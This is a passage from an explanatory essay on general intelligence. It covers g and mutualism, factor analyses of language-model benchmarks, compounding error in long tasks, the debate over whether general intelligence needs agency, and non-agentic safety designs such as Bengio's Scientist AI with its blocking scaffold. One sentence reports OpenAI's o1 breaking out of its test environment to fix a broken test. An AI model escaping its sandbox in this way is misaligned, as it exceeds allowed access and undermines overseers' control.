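Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, Kᵢ is its unaided limit (the level it would reach without help from other abilities), and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Suppose vocabulary and reasoning are the only abilities, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.5. A child whose unaided limits are 6 and 6 ends up at 12 on both. A child whose limits are 12 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning ends up at 20 and 16. The second child reasons better, though both have the same unaided limit for reasoning. If the two limits are unrelated across a population and vary equally, the final scores still correlate at 0.8, without any common cause.

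There is some direct evidence for mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) reports on adolescents and young adults who were tested twice. Those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary, and those who started with better vocabulary improved more in reasoning, though the standardised effects were small (0.14 and 0.20). *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated the result with 227 children aged six to eight.

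A third explanation comes from Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*. They argue that each test question draws on several mental processes and that different tests draw on overlapping sets. Executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, come into so many tests that a weakness there lowers scores almost everywhere. Conway and colleagues give the formula for the chance that a person answers a question correctly:

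P = product, over the domains the question needs, of eˢ ÷ (1 + eˢ)

s = sum, over the processes in that domain, of a × (Θ − b)

Θ is the person's level on a process, b is the question's difficulty in that domain, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak performers. Because s is a sum, a strong spatial process can make up for a weak spatial one, but the domains are multiplied together, so strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another.

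If a puzzle needs both executive and spatial processes, someone with s = 0 in both domains has a 50% chance of getting through each, and so a 25% chance of solving the puzzle. Someone with s = 4 for executive processes and s = −4 for spatial ones has the same total, but their chances are 98% and 2%, which gives them less than a 2% chance of solving it. The formula uses both rules from the previous section, each at a different level. It applies to each question separately, so a person with no spatial ability can still answer every question that doesn't need it.

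Test scores alone can't settle which explanation is right. Van der Maas and colleagues note that the simplest forms of mutualism and a common cause predict exactly the same pattern of correlations. Kovacs and Conway simulated data from their theory, which includes no general ability, and found that a general-factor model fit the data. Each account also has difficulties. After a century of work, researchers don't agree on what the common cause is. Gilles Gignac argues against mutualism on the grounds that g is already stable at age three, before abilities have had much time to improve one another, but van der Maas and Kan dispute his reasoning. Critics of overlap theories point to very narrow tests that still correlate strongly with g.

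### Why g doesn't show how one mind works

Test data show that someone who beats most people at vocabulary will probably beat them at mental rotation too. Kovacs and Conway distinguish this from the claim that the person uses the same general ability for both, which the test data don't support. Brain injuries are evidence against that claim, since they can damage spatial ability and spare verbal ability, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway add that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have abilities and limits but no g, because g describes differences between people.

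Correlations also can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each depended on a separate gene that only 20% of people carried, just one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Parts that are useless without each other therefore tend to become universal in a species, and whatever is universal can't explain why one person scores higher than another. In machines, correlations also miss abilities that every system lacks. If all the models in a study score zero for lasting memory, memory correlates with nothing and drops out of the analysis, however much the lack of it limits them.

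A strong correlation doesn't even show whether abilities add or multiply. The table uses invented systems with two abilities, each scored out of 100.

| System | Ability A | Ability B | Average | Product ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Middling | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Strong | 80 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Uneven | 90 | 10 | 50 | 9 |

For the weak, middling and strong systems, the average and the product correlate at 0.985, so a researcher with only those three could hardly tell which rule applied. The uneven system ties with the middling one on the average but scores far lower on the product. Evidence about the rule therefore has to come from systems with uneven abilities or from experiments that change one ability at a time.

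Reynolds's proposal for weighting abilities has a related weakness. He thinks equal weights undervalue the abilities that hold the cluster together, so he suggests weights based mostly on how strongly each ability correlates with g in people. His illustrative weights give reasoning 14%, long-term memory storage 7% and speed 6%. Applied to the scores in the previous section, they raise GPT-5 from 57 to 64, because some of the abilities in which it was weakest get little weight. A system with perfect scores except for a zero in memory storage would get 93, compared with 90 under equal weights, even though Reynolds objects that equal weights already score such a system too high.

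### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers have run the same kind of analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample and found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also point to one dominant factor.

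| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | dominant factor, 66% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | one factor, 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | one component, 90% of variance |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also attributes almost 70% of the variance to a single factor, although up to three components were larger than expected by chance. These shares are mostly higher than the 40% to 60% typical of people, which appears to support the core view.

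However, tests can produce a dominant factor without covering every relevant aspect of intelligence. The *ADELE technical blog* partly attributes the conflict between one-factor and three-factor findings to test sets that leave some of these aspects out. Human ability categories also don't carry over neatly to language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac could not get an acceptable fit when they sorted their tests into the ability groups they had expected, so they settled for the general factor plus one that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

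A more serious problem is that AI models differ from one another in ways that people do not. Developers design each model to beat earlier ones, train most of them on overlapping text from the internet, and know which benchmarks the public will look at. If a small, a medium and a large model score 30, 50 and 70 in mathematics and 40, 60 and 80 in law, the scores correlate perfectly, but the cause could be a shared ability or just more training on both subjects. Training scale is a confounder because it raises all the scores and makes the abilities look more closely related than they are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that comparisons across several years inflate correlations because newer models are better at almost any task.

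Krakauer tried to remove part of this effect by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains only part of the common factor. But this correction does not remove the effect of scale. A large and a small model released in the same month still differ in computing power and data, and the large one will probably do better on all five benchmarks. A cleaner test would compare models with the same amount of training but different training material.

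After removing the first component, Krakauer found that competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and programming (0.53), while school arithmetic and graduate-level science were negatively correlated (−0.80). He interprets the mostly negative correlations as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. However, the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a component, subtracting it makes the remainders nearly cancel out, which forces their average correlation to about −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The way the benchmarks group together is more informative than the negative signs, but it is based on 19 models. Krakauer also reports that the general factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among later reasoning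 models, but the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a decline.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) covers a wider range of tests, including computer use and games. The first component captured about half the variance, much less than in studies with fewer and more similar benchmarks. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, hence the name "Claudiness". This is weak but direct evidence that agentic skill can vary separately from other skills. However, agentic benchmarks also contributed to the first component, so agentic skill is far from independent of the others.

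Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies work on them all at once because customers want them all. The second component slightly favours the contingent world. So do the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, unless that training also improves performance on other work. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds and 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, which is consistent with both worlds. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, though outsiders rarely know what that data includes.

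Researchers can also measure breadth without deciding whether a common core exists. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define generality as expected performance across a range of tasks, without assuming a hidden trait behind it. They add that two systems with the same average can differ greatly, since one may fail only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones.

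### From skills to long tasks

Experiments can directly test how skills combine. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained image generators on simple shapes that varied in features such as colour and size, then asked for combinations they had withheld from training. The ability to produce these appeared suddenly because it depended on the product of the separate skills, which makes steady progress on each skill look like a jump in the combined ability. For example, if a model gets shape, colour and size each right half the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole picture right 12.5% of the time. At 90% each, it gets the whole picture right 73% of the time.

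The experiment shows a product rule in a small artificial world, but part of the result comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a blue triangle when the request was for a red one. If half-right pictures had earned half marks, the combined score would have risen much more smoothly. How far the result extends to language models doing office work depends on whether partly correct work is also useless in their tasks.

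In a long task, the chances of getting each step right multiply, as in the previous section's ten-step job. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of jobs with 100 necessary steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while one that is 99.9% reliable finishes 90%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, barely visible on a test of single steps, more than doubles the number of finished jobs.

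As in the shorter job, retrying failed steps helps, but the benefit depends on how many mistakes the system detects. In the table, the system can retry each step once, and each attempt still succeeds 99% of the time.

| Mistakes noticed | Jobs finished |
|---|---|
| none | 37% |
| half | 60% |
| nine in ten | 90% |
| all | 99% |

Noticing nine in ten mistakes helps about as much here as making a tenth as many. Reynolds's proposed measure of error correction would detect differences in how often systems notice their mistakes, which a test of single steps would miss.

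The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose each job has 100 steps. If a system misreads the brief in one job out of 100, gets every step of that job wrong and does the other 99 jobs perfectly, its average per step is 99% and it finishes 99% of jobs. If it makes one fatal mistake in every job, its average is still 99%, but it finishes none. We can therefore infer very little about the success rate on whole jobs from the average per step. Retrying helps with slips, but it does little for a misreading that the system repeats each time.

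### Exam questions and paid jobs

Results for current systems show a gap between answering questions and completing jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's.

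One would expect this gap if bottlenecks limited whole jobs. A freelance project may require the agent to understand a vague brief, work with several kinds of file, keep the parts consistent and check the result before sending it. Even an agent with excellent knowledge fails if the final file won't open. The speed of improvement is also consistent with bottlenecks. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. If a project required 100 independent steps to all succeed, reliability per step would need to rise only from about 96.4% to 99.1% to raise the score from 2.5% to 41.3%.

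None of this proves a product rule, because almost any rule can fit two numbers. Three independent requirements, each met 74.2% of the time, would give a success rate of 41%, but nothing in the data shows that there are three. An average fits equally well if the model scores 74.2% on knowledge and 8.4% on everything else a job needs. The percentages also measure different things, since exam questions have definite answers while people judge the projects against professional work. Harder questions or easier projects would shrink the gap without any change in the model.

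A better test would change one ability and leave the rest alone. Reynolds suggests experiments that weaken one component and record what happens to the others. Researchers can't ethically weaken people's memories, but developers can weaken a component of a machine. Suppose an agent's success depends on planning and checking, and a human expert takes over the checking, raising it from 50% to 100%. If success is the product of the two abilities, it rises by 40 points for an agent that plans well 80% of the time, but by only 20 points for one that plans well 40% of the time. If success is their average, both agents gain 25 points.

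## The case that general intelligence requires agency

An experiment of that kind treats planning as one component among several, but some theorists give agency a much larger role. Some include agency in the definition of intelligence. Others argue that nothing means anything to a system without goals of its own, or that a system becomes more capable when it chooses what to compute, read and try. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

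### Scoring a policy in every computable environment

After comparing dozens of informal definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent's policy, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far |
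| μ | an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action |
| E | all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| Υ(π) | the agent's universal intelligence |

Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves that environment's weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 6 bits, and the 6-bit one was chess. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. A chess program that earned 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.016, while a simple learner that earned 0.8 in each of the other two environments and nothing at chess would score 0.3. Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score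 for this reason. The preference for simplicity is extreme, though. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments needing 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments need more.

Some environments reward planning. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward. After climbing, it slides down for a larger reward. Over the first two turns, resting twice earns 3/64, and climbing then sliding earns 16/64. An agent that looks only one turn ahead keeps resting.

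The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter had devised earlier. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) explains that good actions need decisions, decisions need predictions, predictions need models, and models come from past observations. AIXI keeps every program that fits its observations so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. If two programs still fit, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter gets 80% of the weight and the longer 20%. Suppose going left gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer, while going right gives 0.5 under both. AIXI goes left, because the expected reward is 0.8 rather than 0.5. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, so it is only a theoretical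 upper limit.

### A result or a choice of definition?

The formula scores only policies that act, but that follows from how Legg and Hutter set up the problem. They allow that something without an objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they exclude such cases because the intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. But an examiner can observe the intelligence of a system with no goals by asking it questions and marking the answers.

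The formula even covers such an exam. The question is the observation, the answer is the action, and the reward depends on whether the answer is right. A frozen model that answers one question at a time is an agent in this sense, although it does not pursue anything over time. Agency that includes such pursuit matters only in environments like the slide, where an action now changes what the agent can gain later.

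Passive prediction also has its own theoretical ideal, Solomonoff induction, which weights programs by length as AIXI does but only predicts what comes next. It also has a test, the C-Test, which includes questions such as how to continue the sequence a, d, g, j. Legg and Hutter prefer active environments because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". That is a good reason to measure action if the goal is a machine that succeeds in the world, but it does not show that a system that only predicts lacks intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) starts from the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given ones, and derives Legg and Hutter's measure as the special case in which the examples are successful sequences of behaviour.

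Accepting the formula isn't enough to show that agency is essential, because the formula is a weighted sum and therefore additive in the sense of the earlier sections. A system that never plans loses the reward it would have earned in environments that need planning and keeps the rest. How much it loses depends on the weights, which depend on the program lengths that K measures. Those lengths vary with the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

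Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this dependence has no limit. They built a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment in which any departure from one chosen policy brings zero reward for ever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects a tolerable reward, so it never learns whether departing from it would really be punished. With a suitable machine, any computable policy, even repeating the same action for ever, comes arbitrarily close to the top score. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent systems, but nobody has found a machine that is uniquely natural. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects basing the weights on simplicity.

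### Aguirre's three parts

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who writes on AI policy, makes autonomy an explicit condition of AGI. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, he defines full AGI as a system that performs roughly all human intellectual tasks (generality) at or above expert level (intelligence) without needing help or oversight (autonomy). He notes that no single human meets this standard, which is far higher than the typical-adult benchmark used elsewhere.

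A system that matches experts at most tasks but has limited autonomy counts only as partial AGI. If a company that owns a full AGI starts requiring a person to approve every step, the system keeps the same knowledge and reasoning but no longer works autonomously. Whether it is still a full AGI depends on whether autonomy means being able to work alone or being allowed to.

Aguirre includes autonomy in the definition of AGI because he draws the lines between kinds of AI where their effects on society change. An employer, for example, can replace a project manager only with a system that works unsupervised. But Keep the Future Human also describes "Tool AI", which can combine general-purpose ability with guaranteed human control. Aguirre therefore treats autonomy as a requirement for the label AGI, but not for general-purpose ability.

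### Does meaning require self-direction?

Some philosophers and biologists argue that problems exist only in relation to goals. A locked door, for example, is a problem only for someone who wants to get through it. On this view, a system that takes all its goals from other people can solve the problems they set but can't find its own. If general intelligence includes noticing what matters in a new situation, it would require self-directed activity.

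Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a window open. Each use depends on what someone is trying to do and what else is available, and every new invention adds more uses. On this view, a designer who gives a machine a fixed set of possibilities always leaves some out, whereas a living thing keeps finding new ones because it has needs to meet.

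*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) reports a related argument from Pezzulo, Parr and Friston that passive generative AI can't genuinely make sense of the world because it lacks the feedback loop in which a creature acts, perceives the result and acts again. For example, a child learns what "hot" means partly by touching a radiator and pulling away, while a text model learns it from sentences written by people who have done so.

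In *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, the philosopher Kyambadde (2023) traces autonomy to qualitative states, such as joy, hunger and the feel of touch. These states connect a creature's thoughts to the world, so that the thoughts have meaning without an outside interpreter, and let the creature control its own actions, so that the actions count as its own. Kyambadde contrasts this with Tik-Tok, the clockwork man of the Oz books, who thinks, speaks and acts but can't wind himself up and has no feelings. The thesis leaves open the possibility of generally intelligent machines. It proposes two design principles that would give a computational model the same two functions, and describes a simple model built on them.

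Computationalists, who hold that thinking is a form of computation, reply that the right computation is enough for intelligence, whatever the system does or doesn't experience. Legg and Hutter make a similar reply to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for shuffling symbols so well that outsiders take the room for a Chinese speaker. They argue that if understanding affects performance, a broad enough test will detect it, and if it doesn't, there is no practical reason to care about it. A critic must then name a task at which systems without self-direction fail.

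Finding new uses for objects is the obvious candidate for an ability that requires agency, but a system can find new uses without being given a list of them. A short program can keep printing whole numbers that nobody wrote down beforehand. Similarly, a system that represents a screwdriver as a thin, stiff rod can work out that it will prise off a lid. A critic can answer that the system's concepts still limit which uses it can represent, and a computationalist can reply that systems learn new concepts. In the mathematical proofs described earlier, AI systems found routes that nobody had listed, but in mathematics someone else usually supplies the problem and the standard of success. A fairer test would put a system in an unfamiliar workshop and leave it to discover what needs fixing.

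The origin of a goal is also a poor test of whether a mind is general. People did not choose to feel hunger or to care about their children. AIXI also takes its reward from outside, and although *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to other kinds of goals, someone still has to specify them. If inherited goals are enough to make things matter to a person, a critic has to explain why designed goals could not do the same for a machine. Kyambadde answers that the machine needs states that work as feelings do. This is a condition on the machine's internal design, so no score on a set of tasks can confirm that it is met.

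### Gwern's argument against tools

One practical argument for agency does not depend on the question of meaning. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern compares tools with agents, using a distinction from Holden Karnofsky. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the answer to a person, while an agent carries it out. For example, Google Maps suggests a route, and a self-driving car drives it.

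Agents have an economic advantage because people are slow. If human oversight takes up half of a trading system's decision time, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. The better the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person. This explains why companies build agents, but a trading system that no longer waits for approval is faster without being any more intelligent.

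Gwern's argument about intelligence is that learning and reasoning involve many choices, and that a system does better if it learns to make them well.

| Where the choice arises | What the system chooses |
|---|---|
| During a computation | which parts of the input to concentrate on, and how long to keep computing |
| During training | which examples to study next, and how far to adjust the weights |
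| In gathering data | which new examples to ask about |
| In design | the architecture and settings of the network |
| In the outside world | which moves or experiments to try |

A learner that chooses its own data can need far fewer examples. Suppose a machine rejects parts above some unknown length between 0 and 1,000 micrometres, and a learner has to find the cut-off to within a micrometre. Testing lengths at random takes on the order of 1,000 tests, but always testing the middle of the remaining range takes about ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites a toy problem in which the number of examples needed falls in the same way, from roughly 1/ε to the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed.

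Sometimes a passive learner never sees the data it needs. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because a grip takes a long series of precise movements. An agent can try its best guess, see how close it came and try again. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, because self-play let it explore positions that never appeared in those games.

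Gwern adds a short proof. An agent can always behave as a tool by only giving answers, so it can match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. This holds if the agent has enough data to tell these cases apart and plans far enough ahead for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

The proof allows for the agent and the tool to perform equally well, as Gwern acknowledges, and it doesn't account for limited computing power. An agent that uses some of a fixed computing budget on exploration has less left for learning to predict, so the tool may predict better. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, can need more computation to train and sometimes need more data, and he calls reinforcement learning (learning from reward) a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The claim is about the best performance that each kind of system eventually reaches.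 Genewein and colleagues cite work suggesting that AIXI's predictor could in principle handle most of the difficulty, with planning added on top. Agency would then still be necessary for acting well, but it would be a small part of the system.

Gwern also uses "action" very broadly. Attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others, is part of nearly every modern language model. If attention counts as agency, nearly every chatbot is an agent, and the claim that intelligence requires agency rules out almost nothing. The rule of testing the middle of the range fits in a few lines of code and is very different from an autonomous system that sets its own projects. Only the examples at the bottom of the table, where a system acts on the world and learns from the result, involve agency in the ordinary sense.

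Even in those examples, agency may belong only to the training process, as with the frozen diagnostic system described earlier. A frozen AlphaGo could still recommend moves to a human player. People can also run experiments and give a passive model the results, though this is slower than having the model run them itself. Gwern himself cites Eric Drexler's argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

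Two shorter pieces describe how tools might turn into agents. *Tools want to become agents* considers what happens when someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal. The tool is the most capable resource the person has, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, citing OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Both pieces give reasons to expect capable systems to become agents, but neither shows that a system has to be an agent to become capable. The first even assumes that a tool can be capable enough to find the best plan before it becomes an agent.

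### What a competent agent must have learned

A theorem about agents and world models may look like proof that general intelligence requires agency. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action in each situation is to lead to each possible next situation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a world model, because a machine can react directly to the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have one if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

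They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other. The odds never change, and the agent always has at least two actions. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the workshop, then repair the machine", or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. Anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can then work out the odds in its environment, with an error no greater than this:

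error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability of moving from one particular state to another after a particular action. If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps (n = 101, δ = 0.5), the error is at most 10 percentage points when P is 50%. If the agent can do the same on goals of up to 10,001 steps, the limit falls to one point. The error can be larger relative to P for rare events. When P is 1%, the 101-step agent's error could be about two points, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

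The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever sometimes jams. An investigator asks the agent to pull it 100 times with either at most 30 jams or more than 30, and sees which task it attempts. The investigator then repeats the offer with other cutoffs. If the agent switches from one task to the other at around 40, the lever jams about 40% of the time. An agent that chooses well must therefore have information about the lever in its policy, even if its designers never gave it a model.

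Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the odds with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action, even perfect behaviour may reveal nothing about the odds. The original theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, though a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends it to partly hidden settings.

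The theorem shows that an agent that pursues goals competently must have a world model. An argument that general intelligence requires agency would need the converse, that a system with knowledge or understanding must pursue goals, and Richens and colleagues do not prove that. They show only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Calculating a good policy from an accurate world model also requires a goal and a planner. A weather forecasting program, for example, can hold a detailed model of the atmosphere without trying to change the weather.

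The theorem gives more support to the idea that agency helps produce general intelligence. The proof assumes competence at only about n fairly simple goals, yet the resulting model contains, in principle, enough information to plan for any other goal in the same environment. Training a system to pursue a modest set of goals could therefore give it knowledge useful for many other goals. The theorem does not settle whether a system can gain the same knowledge by predicting text or other recorded data.

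## The case that general intelligence can exist without agency

The weather forecasting program takes no action, but it covers only one subject. Anyone who thinks that general intelligence can exist without agency has to describe a system that is just as passive but covers nearly everything. Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have proposed detailed designs. Drexler's design spreads general ability over many limited services, while Bengio's puts it in a system that only explains and predicts.

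### General ability as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) takes as its basic unit the service, a limited task such as translation, which ends once the text is translated. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but training it for quality and efficiency would focus that knowledge on the text it is translating. A system can therefore have very broad knowledge and still perform only one narrow task.

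Generality comes from the whole collection of services, especially those that build other services, rather than from any single service such as a translator. Suppose a hospital wants a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and no such program exists. One service interprets the request and prompts the user to clarify anything unclear. Others suggest designs, build and test the program, monitor it in use and upgrade it after complaints. Drexler equates general intelligence with this capacity to develop new capabilities.

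In this model, learning happens during development, and the finished product need not learn at all. In one of Drexler's examples, a central process can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and send improved software to every self-driving car. The collection can also supply agents. Drexler expects people to want systems that plan and act, but denies that general ability depends on them.

Drexler wrote before most AI products were based on large language models, and has since extended the idea to include them. One model now translates, writes programs and gives advice, so a single component provides much of the generality. This does little to weaken the argument, because the model can still do each job separately and then stop.

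A more serious difficulty is that the development services together look rather like an agent. To pursue a goal, they choose a design, try it, observe the result and change it. Drexler argues that a system of rational agents need not pursue any single goal of its own, and in the example the hospital sets the goal. This rules out a unified agent with open-ended goals, but the development process still involves plenty of ordinary agency. Drexler also allows that human-like learning may be essential to developing general intelligence, and that developers could then apply the resulting skills to limited tasks. The services model is therefore better evidence that general intelligence can be used without agency than that it can be developed without agency.

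### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence (acquiring and using knowledge). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. The paper's proposed system, Scientist AI, would have intelligence but no goals, and its only affordance would be reporting probabilities. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale also treats autonomy separately from capability.

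Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data and weights them by length, as AIXI does, and by how well they fit. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory), summed over all theories

Suppose two theories could explain why a factory's pump keeps failing. Theory A is three bits shorter than theory B, which gives it eight times the starting weight, but the observed failures are four times as likely under B. A therefore ends up with twice the weight of B, or two thirds against one third. If the chance that restarting the pump will burst a pipe is 0% under A and 30% under B, the machine outputs 10%, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would output 0%.

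Nothing in this calculation favours one outcome over another. Bengio and colleagues compare it with a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities, which has no goal. A classifier would have a preference if it artificially gave one category double weight. They also think a language model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own, although later training on human approval typically gives it some.

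Science also requires experiments, and Bengio and colleagues argue that predicted probabilities are enough to design them. If theory A gives a 90% chance of finding rust inside the pump and theory B gives 10%, an inspection will help to separate them, but it won't if both give 50%. A technician can do the inspection and report the result.

Finding good theories is harder than averaging over them. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, because the learner sees how good a theory is only after trying it. Gwern's argument about learning to choose well applies here, but these choices change only the system's internal parameters. The search methods are also unproven at scale. By 2025, researchers had tried them only on domain-specific theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

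Bengio and colleagues concede that many human tasks would require agency, but they argue that a system can understand the world without it. A definition of AGI that requires autonomous work would still exclude Scientist AI.

### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026 Canada committed C$150 million to the project and Germany committed €100 million, as TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported.

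*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The design's central component, the Predictor, learns from data that separate what people say from what is true. Suppose an engineer's report describes a sea wall as safe. An ordinary language model learns what such an engineer would write next. The Predictor receives the report as a record that someone made the claim, and has to estimate whether the wall is safe. Similarly, it has to explain the goals expressed in a text as facts about the writer, rather than imitate them.

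Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Any agency is in a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that people can inspect. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the scaffold can block the action if the predicted risk is too high.

Even a pure forecaster can influence events. If a trusted system gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. If it had said 5%, the bank might have survived, and that forecast would have been accurate too. Choosing which forecast to give can therefore affect whether the bank fails. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, under explicit rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also attributes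 the ambiguity about which forecast to give to the scaffold, not the Predictor.

The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

risk ≤ C × R

If untrained Predictors are grouped by how much error they make, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards such errors. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

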